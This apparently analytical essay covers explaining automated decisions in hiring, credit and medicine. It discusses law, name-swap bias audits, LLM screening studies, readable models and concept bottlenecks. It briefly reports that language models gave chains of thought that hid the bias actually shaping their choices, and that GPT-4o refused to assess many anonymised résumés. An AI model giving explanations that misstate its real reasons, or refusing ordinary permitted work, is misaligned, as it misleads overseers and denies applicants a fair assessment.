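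In June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The claims include disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge found this "odd" for a company based in California, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

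Mobley's case relies mainly on disparate impact, so he can win without proving why any one employer turned him down. Two other applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, are seeking information about how they were assessed. In January 2026 they sued Eightfold, another maker of hiring software, in California, alleging that it secretly compiles reports on applicants and scores how well each one suits a job. They argue that this makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law that covers credit reports and background checks. Eightfold denies wrongdoing and says it uses data that candidates share or that its customers provide.

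If Kistler and Bhaumik are right, an employer would have to give an applicant a copy of the report before rejecting her because of it, and she could dispute any errors. The payroll clerk could check that her jobs and dates were correct, but she would not necessarily learn from a correct report that the gap was why she was rejected.

The feedback given to a rejected applicant can unintentionally reveal possible discrimination. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint against the software company HireVue and its customer Intuit on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman. According to Creel and Rynarzewska, the complaint alleges that an AI video-interview tool discriminated against her and produced feedback advising her to "practice active listening". If so, that advice gave her a reason to suspect that the tool had penalised her for being deaf. Less suspicious feedback,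 such as a comment about leadership experience, would have led her to work on her leadership instead.

### What European law entitles an applicant to know

European Union law comes closer to giving applicants a right to the actual reason. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her personal data to reach that result.

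I read those two words as excluding a post hoc rationale, because an explanation written to fit a rejection describes principles that nobody applied. The Court also held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough, because the customer could not understand either. Telling her how much a change in her data would have changed the result might be enough.

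That amounts to reporting the result of an ablation test, so it could mislead the payroll clerk if her gap and her missing skill were each enough to reject her. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see.

The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. The Court held in 2023 that producing a credit score can be such a decision if the lender that receives the score relies heavily on it. By the same logic, the right probably applies when an employer interviews only people above a cut-off score, but probably not when recruiters read every application and weigh the score among other things.

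Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would fill part of that gap. It entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that seriously affects them, even if a person makes the final choice. The right covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III, so its coverage differs sharply between medicine, legal research and hiring.

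| System | Does Article 86 cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Software that filters or ranks job applicants | Yes | Annex III lists recruitment and selection |
| Diagnostic software regulated as a medical device | Usually not | It counts as high-risk under a separate part of the Act, although Annex III does list emergency patient triage |
| Research tool for lawyers | No | Annex III does not list it |
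| Research tool that helps a judge interpret and apply the law | Yes | Annex III lists systems that assist judicial authorities |

A listed system can be exempt if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people, as software that scores applicants does.

The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This requirement is vaguer than "actually applied". An employer might claim to have complied by saying that the software ranked the payroll clerk's application and that her lack of experience with the program was a main element. A court could read the article more strictly, but there is no settled interpretation yet.

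Applicants may also have to wait to use Article 86 of the AI Act, although the GDPR right already applies. The Act's main rules for hiring systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but during 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, but that chapter contains the test for which systems are high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on the article before December 2027.

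### California, Colorado and New York City

US federal law requires the reasons lenders give for refusing credit to be the actual ones, but employers have no equivalent duty when they reject an applicant. A lender must give its principal reasons on request or tell the applicant how to get them, and under the official interpretation those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. State and city rules on automated hiring differ widely in what an applicant must be told.

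California regulations in force since 1 October 2025 apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring systems and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. They don't entitle an applicant to a reason for her rejection, though the records could help her if she sued. Separate privacy regulations will bring her closer to getting a reason from 1 January 2027. If a business covered by the state's privacy law uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in hiring, it will have to explain on request the logic that produced the output about her. The rule won't cover employers whose recruiters have real authority over each decision.

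Colorado's 2024 AI law would have gone further by requiring employers to state the principal reasons for a rejection, including how and how much the AI system contributed. Legislators delayed the law to 30 June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the new law, an employer must describe in plain language the role the technology played in a rejection, and the applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a human review. That description may be accurate without telling the payroll clerk which fact about her led to her rejection.

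New York City's law, enforced since July 2023, concerns groups more than individuals. An employer that uses an automated tool to make or substantially assist its hiring decisions must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year and publish a summary. The summary gives impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age. The employer must also tell candidates at least ten business days beforehand which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess, but it does not have to tell them afterwards why they were rejected. In December 2025, state auditors found the city's enforcement ineffective. A published ratio of 0.67 would give the women in the earlier example good evidence for a disparate impact claim, but the payroll clerk would still think she had lost the job because she didn't know a program she could have learned in two months.

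## What screening rationales leave out, and how to find it

An employer that suspects names affect its screening software can run a name-swap test, which changes only the name or another identity cue on a résumé and compares the results. The method became famous in 2004, when the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used it to test human recruiters. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent invented résumés in response to job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, and résumés with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

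### A name-swap test, step by step

Suppose the employer wants to test its software on payroll jobs. It would take four steps:

1. Collect 1,000 résumés and remove the names.
2. Make two copies of each résumé. One gets a name more common among White Americans, such as Emily Walsh, and the other gets a name more common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington. The employer should use dozens of names, so that the result doesn't depend on one of them.
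3. Run every copy through the software separately, with the same advertisement and settings.
4. Record which copies the software puts forward for interview, and compare the two copies of each résumé.

The table shows an invented set of results.

| | Black-named copy put forward | Black-named copy rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-named copy put forward | 220 | 80 | 300 |
| White-named copy rejected | 20 | 680 | 700 |
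| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The software puts forward 30% of the White-named copies and 24% of the Black-named ones:

impact ratio = 24% ÷ 30% = 0.80

In 900 of the 1,000 pairs, both copies got the same result, so only the other 100 can show whether the software favours one name. If the software were merely inconsistent, each name would do better in about half of those 100 pairs. A split at least as uneven as 80 to 20 would happen by chance about once in a billion tests.

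Suppose the software also writes a reason for each rejection, and none of the reasons mentions a name. The reason given for one of the 80 Black-named copies that lost out is "only two years of month-end payroll experience", which is true. The White-named copy has the same two years and got an interview, but a recruiter who opens only the rejected file can't know that.

The stated reason may be causally faithful but incomplete. Perhaps the software requires three years of experience from Lakisha and only two from Emily. A third year would have got Lakisha an interview, so "two years of experience" passes an ablation test, but the rationale leaves out that her name also mattered.

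Reading all 760 rejections would not help much either. The software would have rejected 680 of those résumés under either name, and the reasons it gave for rejecting them look just like the reasons it gave for the other 80. An auditor finds the 80 by comparing each résumé's results under the two names. The same comparison works for a single applicant if the employer reruns her application several times under different names.

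### What the four-fifths rule does and does not establish

With a ratio of 0.80, the software only just passes the four-fifths rule. If it had rejected one more Black-named copy, the ratio would have been 0.797 and the software would have failed, though nothing important about it would have changed.

The rule is meant for real applicants, who differ in more than their names. Software can pass it while penalising some names, or fail it without ever reading names, as in the earlier example of a rule about employment gaps that excluded more women than men. In a name-swap test the qualifications are identical, so a reliable difference of any size shows that the name changed some results. A low ratio among real applicants shows only that one group is doing worse, and the employer still has to find out why.

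The ratio also depends heavily on how many people get through. A gap of three percentage points gives a ratio of 0.90 if the rates are 30% and 27%, but 0.70 if they are 10% and 7%. Rates of 90% and 75% pass with a ratio of 0.83, although the software rejects the second group two and a half times as often as the first. With ten applicants in each group, a difference of one person can lower the ratio to 0.67, if three get through from one group and two from the other.

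The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978, contain the rule and allow for some of these problems. Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference could still count as adverse impact if it was both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not count if it was based on small numbers. An employer that reports only whether its ratio is above 0.8 therefore omits much of what the Guidelines called for.

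### When names change the result but not the reasons

Language models behave like the software in the example. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models decide which applicants to interview. Telling a model not to discriminate seemed to work in simple tests, but it stopped working when the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants. The models also inferred race or gender from subtler cues, such as the college an applicant had attended, and their chains of thought showed no sign of the resulting bias.

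Names can also affect models' salary estimates. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate a salary for each applicant and write a short recommendation. In one experiment with 300 résumés, they independently varied the name, title and pronouns (for example, from "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)" to "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)") and the descriptive wording (such as "empathetic" or "decisive"). When the wording stayed the same and the model played an ordinary recruiter, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate by $911 to $1,208 in three of the four models.

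The recommendations hardly changed. Keita and colleagues measured how many of the adjectives suggested warmth and how many suggested agency, meaning assertiveness. Only one of 16 comparisons showed a statistically significant effect of the name, title and pronouns, and there the model used fewer assertive adjectives for men. This evidence is weaker here than Karvonen and Marks's, because each model wrote the recommendation in reply to a separate request and never offered it as the reason for the salary, and because a count of adjectives can't show whether a text mentions gender.

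Some employers may hope that a model will decide more fairly if it has to explain itself first. Tan, Khoo and colleagues tested this in Singapore in *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026). They generated a résumé without a name for each of 100 real job descriptions, then made 40 variants of each résumé by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. Eighteen models scored all 4,100 résumés from 1 to 100.

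All 41 versions for a job had the same qualifications, so a fair model would have given them the same score. But a typical group's versions reached the top score only about 30% of the time, and the gap between the most and least favoured groups averaged 6.3 percentage points. When the models had to write two or three sentences of explanation before the score, the gap was 7.2 points. In a separate test, in which the models compared two résumés directly, the gap rose from 6.5 points to 7.2 with explanations.

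When Tan and colleagues asked models for explanations, some improved and others got worse, and none of the tests for a consistent direction was significant. These results don't establish the paper's claim that asking for explanations may amplify bias, but they also give no sign that explanations helped. Adding a rationale to screening software gives an employer more text to read and probably doesn't change the decisions.

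### Why studies disagree about who benefits

Karvonen and Marks found a preference for Black and female applicants, Keita and colleagues found higher salaries for men, and Tan and colleagues found that Chinese and Caucasian men did best while Malay and Indian women tended to do worst.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, argue that the direction of bias has changed over time. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented applicants each, matched to real US job postings, and asked for a one-word answer on whether to offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, said yes only to the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only to the Black-named one in 443:

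gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

Of the 13 models released since then, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear preference. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to reduce bias first overcorrected and then brought models closer to neutral.

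That is plausible, but the reversal depends on a single model from 2023. It also doesn't extend to pay. In Keita and colleagues' main experiment, with 2,484 résumés, all five models gave the male versions higher average salaries, by 1.0% to 2.8%. A DeepSeek model favoured women by 2.12 points for phone interviews in Gao's study, while a closely related model in Keita's estimated salaries 1.47% higher for men when only the name, title and pronouns changed. These results are compatible. A model could recommend more women for interview and still estimate lower salaries for them, because women earn less on average and its training text reflects that.

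Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers changed. In Keita's main experiment, the male and female versions differed in descriptive wording as well as names. For GPT-4o-mini, the wording seems to account for the whole salary gap, because changing only the name, title and pronouns to a man's lowered the estimate slightly, and that difference was not statistically significant.

The wording of the job advertisement can matter too. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that six small models rated women as weaker matches when the advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive". Words such as "collaborative" and "supportive" partly reversed this effect.

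An employer therefore has to run the test on its own software, with its own job advertisements and instructions, to find out which group the software disadvantages. It has to repeat the test when the vendor changes the model. It also has to test each output it uses, because software that shortlists fairly may still suggest unfair salaries.

### Removing the name

The obvious remedy is to hide names from the software. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, using five models and 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format. With names visible, women scored 0.16 points higher than men on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference, but removing the names eliminated nearly all of the gap.

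The design largely guaranteed that result. The male and female versions differed only in the name, so without it the models were scoring the same résumé twice. Real résumés contain other cues, which Tan and colleagues studied. The models they tested could identify an applicant's ethnic group almost perfectly from résumés without names (F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997). Gemini 3 Flash needed only the list of languages to do this. It needed more information to identify gender, and its F1 score rose from 0.47 with languages alone to 0.98 when the résumé also listed activities, volunteering and hobbies.

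Some of those details could be legitimate reasons to prefer someone. A robotics club, for example, may suggest technical interest. But Tan and colleagues also ran a version in which the résumés differed only in the stated language, for jobs that didn't require any particular language. The Chinese-associated résumé won most often in all four models they tested.

Hiding names is still worth doing because it easily removes one cue, but it can have side effects. In Hoffstedde's study, GPT-4o refused to assess 42% of the résumés after a privacy filter had replaced the name with a placeholder. An employer that hides names should also test the software by swapping languages, clubs and colleges instead of names, because swapping names will reveal nothing if the software never receives them.

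### Whether a recruiter would notice

Many employers say that a person makes the final decision. Kyra Wilson and colleagues tested how much protection this gives in a 2025 experiment in which 528 participants chose between applicants of different races. Without AI, or with an unbiased simulated AI system, participants picked applicants from each group at equal rates. When the researchers biased the system towards particular groups, participants followed that bias up to 90% of the time. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite this figure as evidence that human review does not reliably correct bias.

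The 90% is the highest rate in the experiment, not the average, and a simulation can't show exactly what experienced recruiters would do in their own jobs. But even much weaker influence would be a problem. If recruiters accepted the software's recommendation 90% of the time and treated both groups equally in the other 10%, the six-point gap in the name-swap example would shrink only to 5.4 points.

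The participants chose evenly without the biased advice, so they were not simply using it as an excuse for existing prejudice. They had no easy way to see the bias, because each recommendation concerned a few applicants and the pattern appeared only across many. A written reason would not have solved this. The recruiter who reads "only two years of month-end payroll experience" can confirm it in seconds, and confirming it makes the rejection look more sound.

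Like a judge with an AI draft, a recruiter should record her own view before she sees the software's output. She also needs to see some of the applicants the software rejected, because if she reviews only the shortlist, she can't reinstate anyone it left out. The employer should calculate selection rates both before and after the recruiters' decisions, to find out whether their review reduces the gap between groups or leaves it unchanged.

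### An applicant who rebuilt the software

Applicants seldom have the access to run any of these tests, but Chad Markey, a student at an Ivy League medical school, tried. Futurism, summarizing a WIRED investigation, reports that he applied to 82 residencies (hospital training programs) for 2025–26 and was shocked by how many turned him down. He had good grades, strong references and at least ten published papers. He also had three leaves of absence, which his record classed as "voluntary" although he had needed them because of an autoimmune disease that once left him unable to walk for six months.

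Markey suspected Cortex, a program from the company Thalamus that organizes residency applications into a dashboard. According to *The Algorithm Ate My Residency (And Other Stories for Employers)*, an article by the law firm Kelley Drye, he generated 6,000 artificial applicants and used AI coding tools to build his own version of the system from Thalamus's patents. His version scored applications much higher if they described a leave in medical terms than if they gave only "personal reasons". He also requested his data under New Hampshire's privacy law.

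This was a name-swap test that varied the description of the leave instead of the name. It showed how a system built from the patents could treat someone like Markey, but not how Cortex treated him. A company may patent features it never puts into its product, and Thalamus denied that it had scored or ranked any applicants that season. It isn't clear how many of his 82 programs used Cortex, though five told WIRED that they did not. Thalamus said in *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (October 2025) that only about 10% of programs had used Cortex to evaluate and select applicants so far that season, which would be about eight of Markey's 82 if his were typical.

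Markey then emailed programs directly and got ten offers, which Futurism treats as the decisive evidence. The offers suggest that his earlier rejections had little to do with his ability, but they don't show that software caused the rejections. An email from an applicant with an unusual story might persuade a busy doctor to open a file she had skipped for some other reason.

Thalamus has acknowledged a different fault, in which Cortex misread some grades when extracting them from transcripts. The company says it has since raised accuracy above 99.3%. At that rate, an applicant with seven extracted grades would still have up to about a 5% chance of at least one error, if errors are independent. Thalamus also says that programs could not use those grades to filter or automatically reject applicants, and that staff who opened the official transcript found the correct grades. An unstated penalty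 for a leave of absence would be much harder to find, because every fact in the file could be correct.

Markey spent months on his investigation, had technical skills that most applicants lack, and still could not find out why he was turned down. Someone with access to Cortex and the programs' settings could have changed the description of the leave on copies of his application and compared the results.

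### Evidence that a score predicts performance

Suppose the software screening payroll clerks passes every swap test, and its explanation correctly identifies the three-year gap in the clerk's employment as the reason for its decision. The employer still wouldn't know whether people with gaps make worse payroll clerks. Professional standards for selection tests call for evidence on this point.

Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer whose selection method had an adverse impact was expected to show that the method was valid. One way was to show that people who scored higher went on to do the job better. Another was to test applicants on a sample of the work itself, such as processing a month's wages. The Guidelines did not accept a vendor's promotional material, testimonials or the popularity of a test as a substitute. A fluent rationale is no better as evidence of validity, because it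 can explain why an applicant looks suitable without showing that such applicants go on to do the job well.

The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, the main US body for psychologists who study work, applied similar principles to AI-based assessments in 2023. Its guidance says scores should predict job performance or another relevant outcome, relate clearly to the job, and stay consistent if the same person is assessed again. It also says assessments should be fair and documented in enough detail for others to audit how developers built and scored them.

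Tests of language models seldom go this far. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of résumés in which one applicant had all the other's relevant qualifications and some extra ones. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better-qualified applicant 96% of the time, and many of the other models did worse. When two applicants were equally qualified, models often picked one instead of declining to choose. Castleman and colleagues call the first measure criterion validity, but it assumes that the qualifications in the advertisement matter. An applicant who has used the named payroll program would count as better than one who hasn't, even if anyone could learn it in two months. Castleman and colleagues accept that a high score on their tests is necessary but not sufficient.

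The employer could test which screening criteria predict accuracy by scoring 300 new payroll clerks when it hires them, hiding the scores from their managers and counting the clerks' errors over the first year. If the higher-scoring half average four errors a month and the lower-scoring half average seven, the overall score helps predict accuracy. But if clerks with and without employment gaps both average 5.5, gaps don't help predict it, and the employer could drop its rule on gaps without increasing errors. The employer can make these comparisons only if it hires some people with low scores and some with gaps, which is impossible if the software has already rejected them all.

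An employer needs both this kind of evidence and a faithful reason. A score can predict performance well on average even if Lakisha has to meet a higher standard than Emily, and a company may honestly report that it rejected someone under a useless rule. The employer also needs the real reason to know which rule to study. In the payroll clerk's case, the files would have led it to compare people who had used the payroll program with people who hadn't, and it would never have looked at the gaps.

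## Systems that compute the result from the stated reasons

The employer would have studied the wrong rule because its software produced the reasons separately from the score. The employer could instead use a system in which the stated reasons determine the result. Three designs are meant to work this way: a points score, a language model that extracts facts to which a fixed rule is applied, and a research tool that must quote a passage before it states a claim.

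### Points scores

Doctors have long used points scores to estimate risk, and a computer can now choose the items and points from data. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018; journal version 2019) gives an example that scores the risk that police will arrest a released prisoner again within three years. The person gets one point for two or more earlier arrests and one for being 18 to 24 on release, and loses a point for being 40 or over. Two other items about earlier arrests can add a point each.

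A total of 0 means a 26.9% risk, 1 means 50.0% and 2 means 73.1%. A 22-year-old with three earlier arrests and no points from the other two items scores 2, while a 45-year-old with the same record scores 0.

To build such a score, a program searches for the points that minimise this sum:

prediction error + λ × number of items

The number λ (lambda) is the penalty for each extra item. If the error is the share of wrong predictions, a λ of 0.01 means the program adds an item only if doing so cuts that share by at least one percentage point.

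The list of points is a causally faithful and complete account of the total, because nothing else goes into the total. The list doesn't show that counting age is fair.

### The model that rated asthma as a lower risk

An additive model extends the points score by replacing fixed points with curves, so risk can rise slowly from age 50 and faster from 66. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used one to re-examine a problem from the 1990s.

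A large research project set out to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks, which nobody could read, gave the most accurate predictions. But another program, which produced readable rules, learned the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent such patients home without that treatment.

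The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered the risk. They could have corrected that fault, but they didn't know whether the networks had learned others, such as a similar rule about pregnant women. They chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each factor a weight. That model had learned the same pattern, but they could see the weight for asthma and change it.

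An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the fault. The patients with asthma in the test data had also received intensive care, so a model that rated them as low-risk would have looked accurate. This is a serious problem for London's argument that tested accuracy can replace an explanation. London could reply that the test was for the wrong task, since doctors needed to know who would die without hospital care. But someone has to notice that mismatch, and in this case people noticed it only because they could read the model's rule.

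The 2015 model reproduced the asthma pattern in the records of 14,199 patients. It also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk, probably for similar reasons. The earlier project had missed these two patterns. An expert can delete the model's term for such a pattern or redraw its curve.

However, deleting a term may not remove its whole effect. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) built an additive model that used health survey answers to identify people who had had a heart attack. It detected 75.4% of the women's heart attacks and 89.0% of the men's. Across repeated runs, deleting every term that involved sex cut the average gap from 12.8 percentage points to 4.3, because other answers still carried some of the same information. Reducing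 the gap to 1.0 required adjusting the scores for women and men separately. In the pneumonia model, a term such as wheezing might likewise preserve part of the asthma effect.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones ("black boxes") afterwards. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, she writes, it would be the same as the model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and its reader can't tell which cases those are.

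A simpler model can closely match a system's outputs and still give the wrong reason for them. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial program, in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on facts correlated with race, such as age and criminal record.

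Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested the accuracy of LIME, a popular method for explaining models that people can't interpret directly, by applying it to their additive model, where they already knew how much each factor mattered. Only about six of the ten factors LIME ranked as most important were in the true top ten.

Complicated models also make clerical mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin describes a rule that uses only three (age, sex and earlier offences) and predicted arrests about as accurately as COMPAS in one Florida county. If staff mistype 1% of inputs, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3% of forms for the three-input rule.

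Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong applies best to explanations of a whole model. A reason for one output can be true without reproducing the model. In the embolism case, "The words in the referral letter determined this suggestion" is a faithful explanation, and a hospital could confirm it with a few reruns. Rudin's warning still applies to a doctor who has no time for reruns and so can't be sure the explanation is faithful.

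Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. She also proposes a weaker rule, which would require companies that sell black boxes to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The weaker rule seems a better place to start, because the accuracy lost by using a readable model varies so much between tasks.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

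Rudin argues that readable models are not necessarily less accurate. Her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables of meaningful facts such as age and blood pressure. She reasons that many models often fit such data about equally well, and that a large enough set of good models probably includes a readable one.

Recent comparisons mostly support her. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) compared seven additive models with seven common methods on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested ten models on answers from 442,067 people. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, their additive model scored 0.843 and the best model 0.844. A review, *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), describes a study of 16 biopharmaceutical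 tasks in which unreadable models were slightly more accurate.

Readable models can perform very differently on the same data. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression came close to XGBoost, a widely used unreadable method, on three of seven datasets, but scored about half as high or worse on three others. In the worst case, its F1 score was 0.358 against 0.974 for XGBoost, while a decision tree, which is also readable, reached 0.932. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared readable methods with one another and found that none was consistently best at sorting cases into categories. Poor results from one readable model therefore don't show that a task needs an unreadable one.

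Some models that researchers call readable are hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, complains that the curves and contour plots in many additive models are too jagged for a practitioner to compare with what she knows. Caruana and colleagues also built a model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For each patient, they showed the six terms that raised the risk most. Those six were real causes of the prediction, but the list was incomplete.

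A readable model can also be accurate for a useless reason. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed two survey answers, about an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, all ten models' scores fell by about 0.05. With those answers included, the predictions partly repeated what doctors had already found, much as the embolism software's output repeated the family doctor's guess. A readable model at least lists "diagnosed with heart disease" among its reasons, so a reader can object to it.

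### Extracting facts for a fixed rule

Résumés and doctors' letters are free text, so the facts in them must be extracted before a points score can be calculated. In an extract-then-rule system, a language model only extracts the facts, and a fixed rule produces the result from them.

Suppose the employer uses this design for its payroll job. The rule gives two points for each full year of month-end payroll work, up to a maximum of six. It adds two points for a payroll certificate and one for having used the program named in the advertisement. Anyone with seven or more points gets an interview. The model reads the payroll clerk's résumé and fills in three values.

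| Fact | Value the model extracts | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Full years of month-end payroll work | 2 | 4 |
| Payroll certificate | Yes | 2 |
| Has used the named program | No | 0 |
| Total | | 6 |

The applicant misses an interview by one point. The rule calculates her score from exactly the reasons it states, so if she spends two months learning the program and applies again with the other extracted values unchanged, she will get an interview. The rule can't deduct points for her three-year employment gap, because it has no item for gaps.

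But the count of two years may be wrong. Her résumé might list two years as a payroll clerk and a third as an accounts assistant who "covered month-end payroll". If the model ignored the third year, the correct total is 8, and she should have had an interview without needing to learn anything new.

The list doesn't show why the model ignored that year. It may have misread the line. Or it may discount work that came before a long gap, or count "covered" as experience for Emily but not for Lakisha. In that case the bias affects the number of years instead of the score, and the rationale still mentions neither the gap nor the name.

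The employer can look for such bias by running the name-swap test on the extracted values as well as the decisions. Testing the values also catches errors that don't change a decision. Small error rates add up across values, as with the grades that Cortex extracted, and this is a reason to keep the number of values low.

If the employer shows the applicant the values and the lines they came from, she can help too, because she knows how long she did payroll work.

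Researchers in Britain's National Health Service tested this design in *Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions Using an Automated Analysis*. Language models read reports on bowel examinations and on the growths doctors removed, matched each tissue sample to the right growth and recorded its features. Fixed rules from a guideline then determined when the patient should have another examination. The researchers tested the models' extraction separately from the final recommendations, which helps show whether a wrong date came from a misread report or a badly written rule.

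*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) describes a similar system for clinical guidelines. The model extracts only the raw evidence, and a program does any calculations and follows the guideline's branches, so the same inputs always lead to the same path. But if the guideline permits several options at the end, a language model chooses among them. The path explains why those options were available but not why the model chose the one it did.

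### Concept bottlenecks and what leaks past them

A concept bottleneck model applies a similar idea inside a neural network. Given a knee X-ray, the network first estimates whether the image shows named concepts, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint. It then predicts arthritis from those estimates. A radiologist who disagrees about the bone spurs can correct that value and see whether the prediction changes.

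The named concepts explain the prediction only if the numbers carry no other information. Suppose the network tends to give bone spurs a probability of 0.93 in older patients and 0.91 in younger ones with the same spurs. The second stage can learn to read age from the difference, while the radiologist sees "bone spurs: yes" both times. Researchers call this leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as accuracy that the true concepts can't account for:

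leakage = the model's accuracy − the best accuracy possible from the true concepts

Hidden information in the concept scores can be measured by subtracting the accuracy that perfect knowledge of the concepts would allow from the model's accuracy, with a negative result counted as zero. If perfect knowledge would allow 80% accuracy and the model reaches 88%, eight percentage points came from something other than the concepts. The exact value of a score such as 0.93 can carry this extra information. A radiologist who replaces the score with "yes" erases it, so a correct change can make the prediction worse.

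*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses that effect as a test. It replaces all the model's estimates with the true values and checks whether accuracy falls. The paper's own design passed, but an older one leaked strongly. A low leakage score can be misleading, though. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored almost zero because it predicted the answer from the image rather than its concepts, which made its list of concepts a post hoc rationale.

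*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and a model that has no concept for scales will recognise reptiles badly unless it gets that information some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks developers can train a model with leakage to still respond properly to corrections. He also argues that when the list is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions.

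I disagree with that last point. A model with no concept for scales will make more mistakes, but if nothing leaks, its second stage still uses only the listed concepts. A hospital might accept some leakage in return for better diagnoses, but an employer that has to give an applicant the actual reason should not.

For the payroll system, this means the model extracts only simple values, such as whole years and yes-or-no answers. If it also rated an applicant's "relevance" as 7.3 out of 10, her name or employment gap could affect the result through that number.

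### Quoting a passage before stating a claim

A legal research tool could work in a similar way. For the shopkeeper who kept paying rent, it would take four steps:

1. Search for passages about rent that a landlord accepts after a lease ends.
2. Copy a passage word for word, and have ordinary software confirm that the words appear on the cited page.
3. Write a claim using only that passage.
4. Leave out any claim that has no passage behind it.

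The exact check in the second step would have blocked the invented quotation from *Washington* in the Farris brief. The third step is not exact, because a quotation doesn't determine a claim the way points determine a total. The tool may overstate what the passage says, or may have chosen the passage to suit an answer it already had, so a lawyer still has to check that the source supports the claim.

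*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a related prototype for records of sworn testimony. It extracts facts from the transcript, each with its page and line numbers, and compares them with an AI-written summary. In one example, the summary says that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited lines mention the $10 million but not life insurance, so the prototype marks the citation as insufficient, a problem that a lawyer who only looked for the figure would have missed.

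The prototype also lists facts that the summary leaves out, which it can do because a transcript is a closed document. A tool that searches all of case law has no complete list of relevant material to check its answer against, so requiring it to quote first doesn't address the omissions that Williams describes. Farzi and colleagues don't report a trial with lawyers, and their prototype relies on a second language model to judge the summary. That model could also make mistakes.

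### Where each design fits

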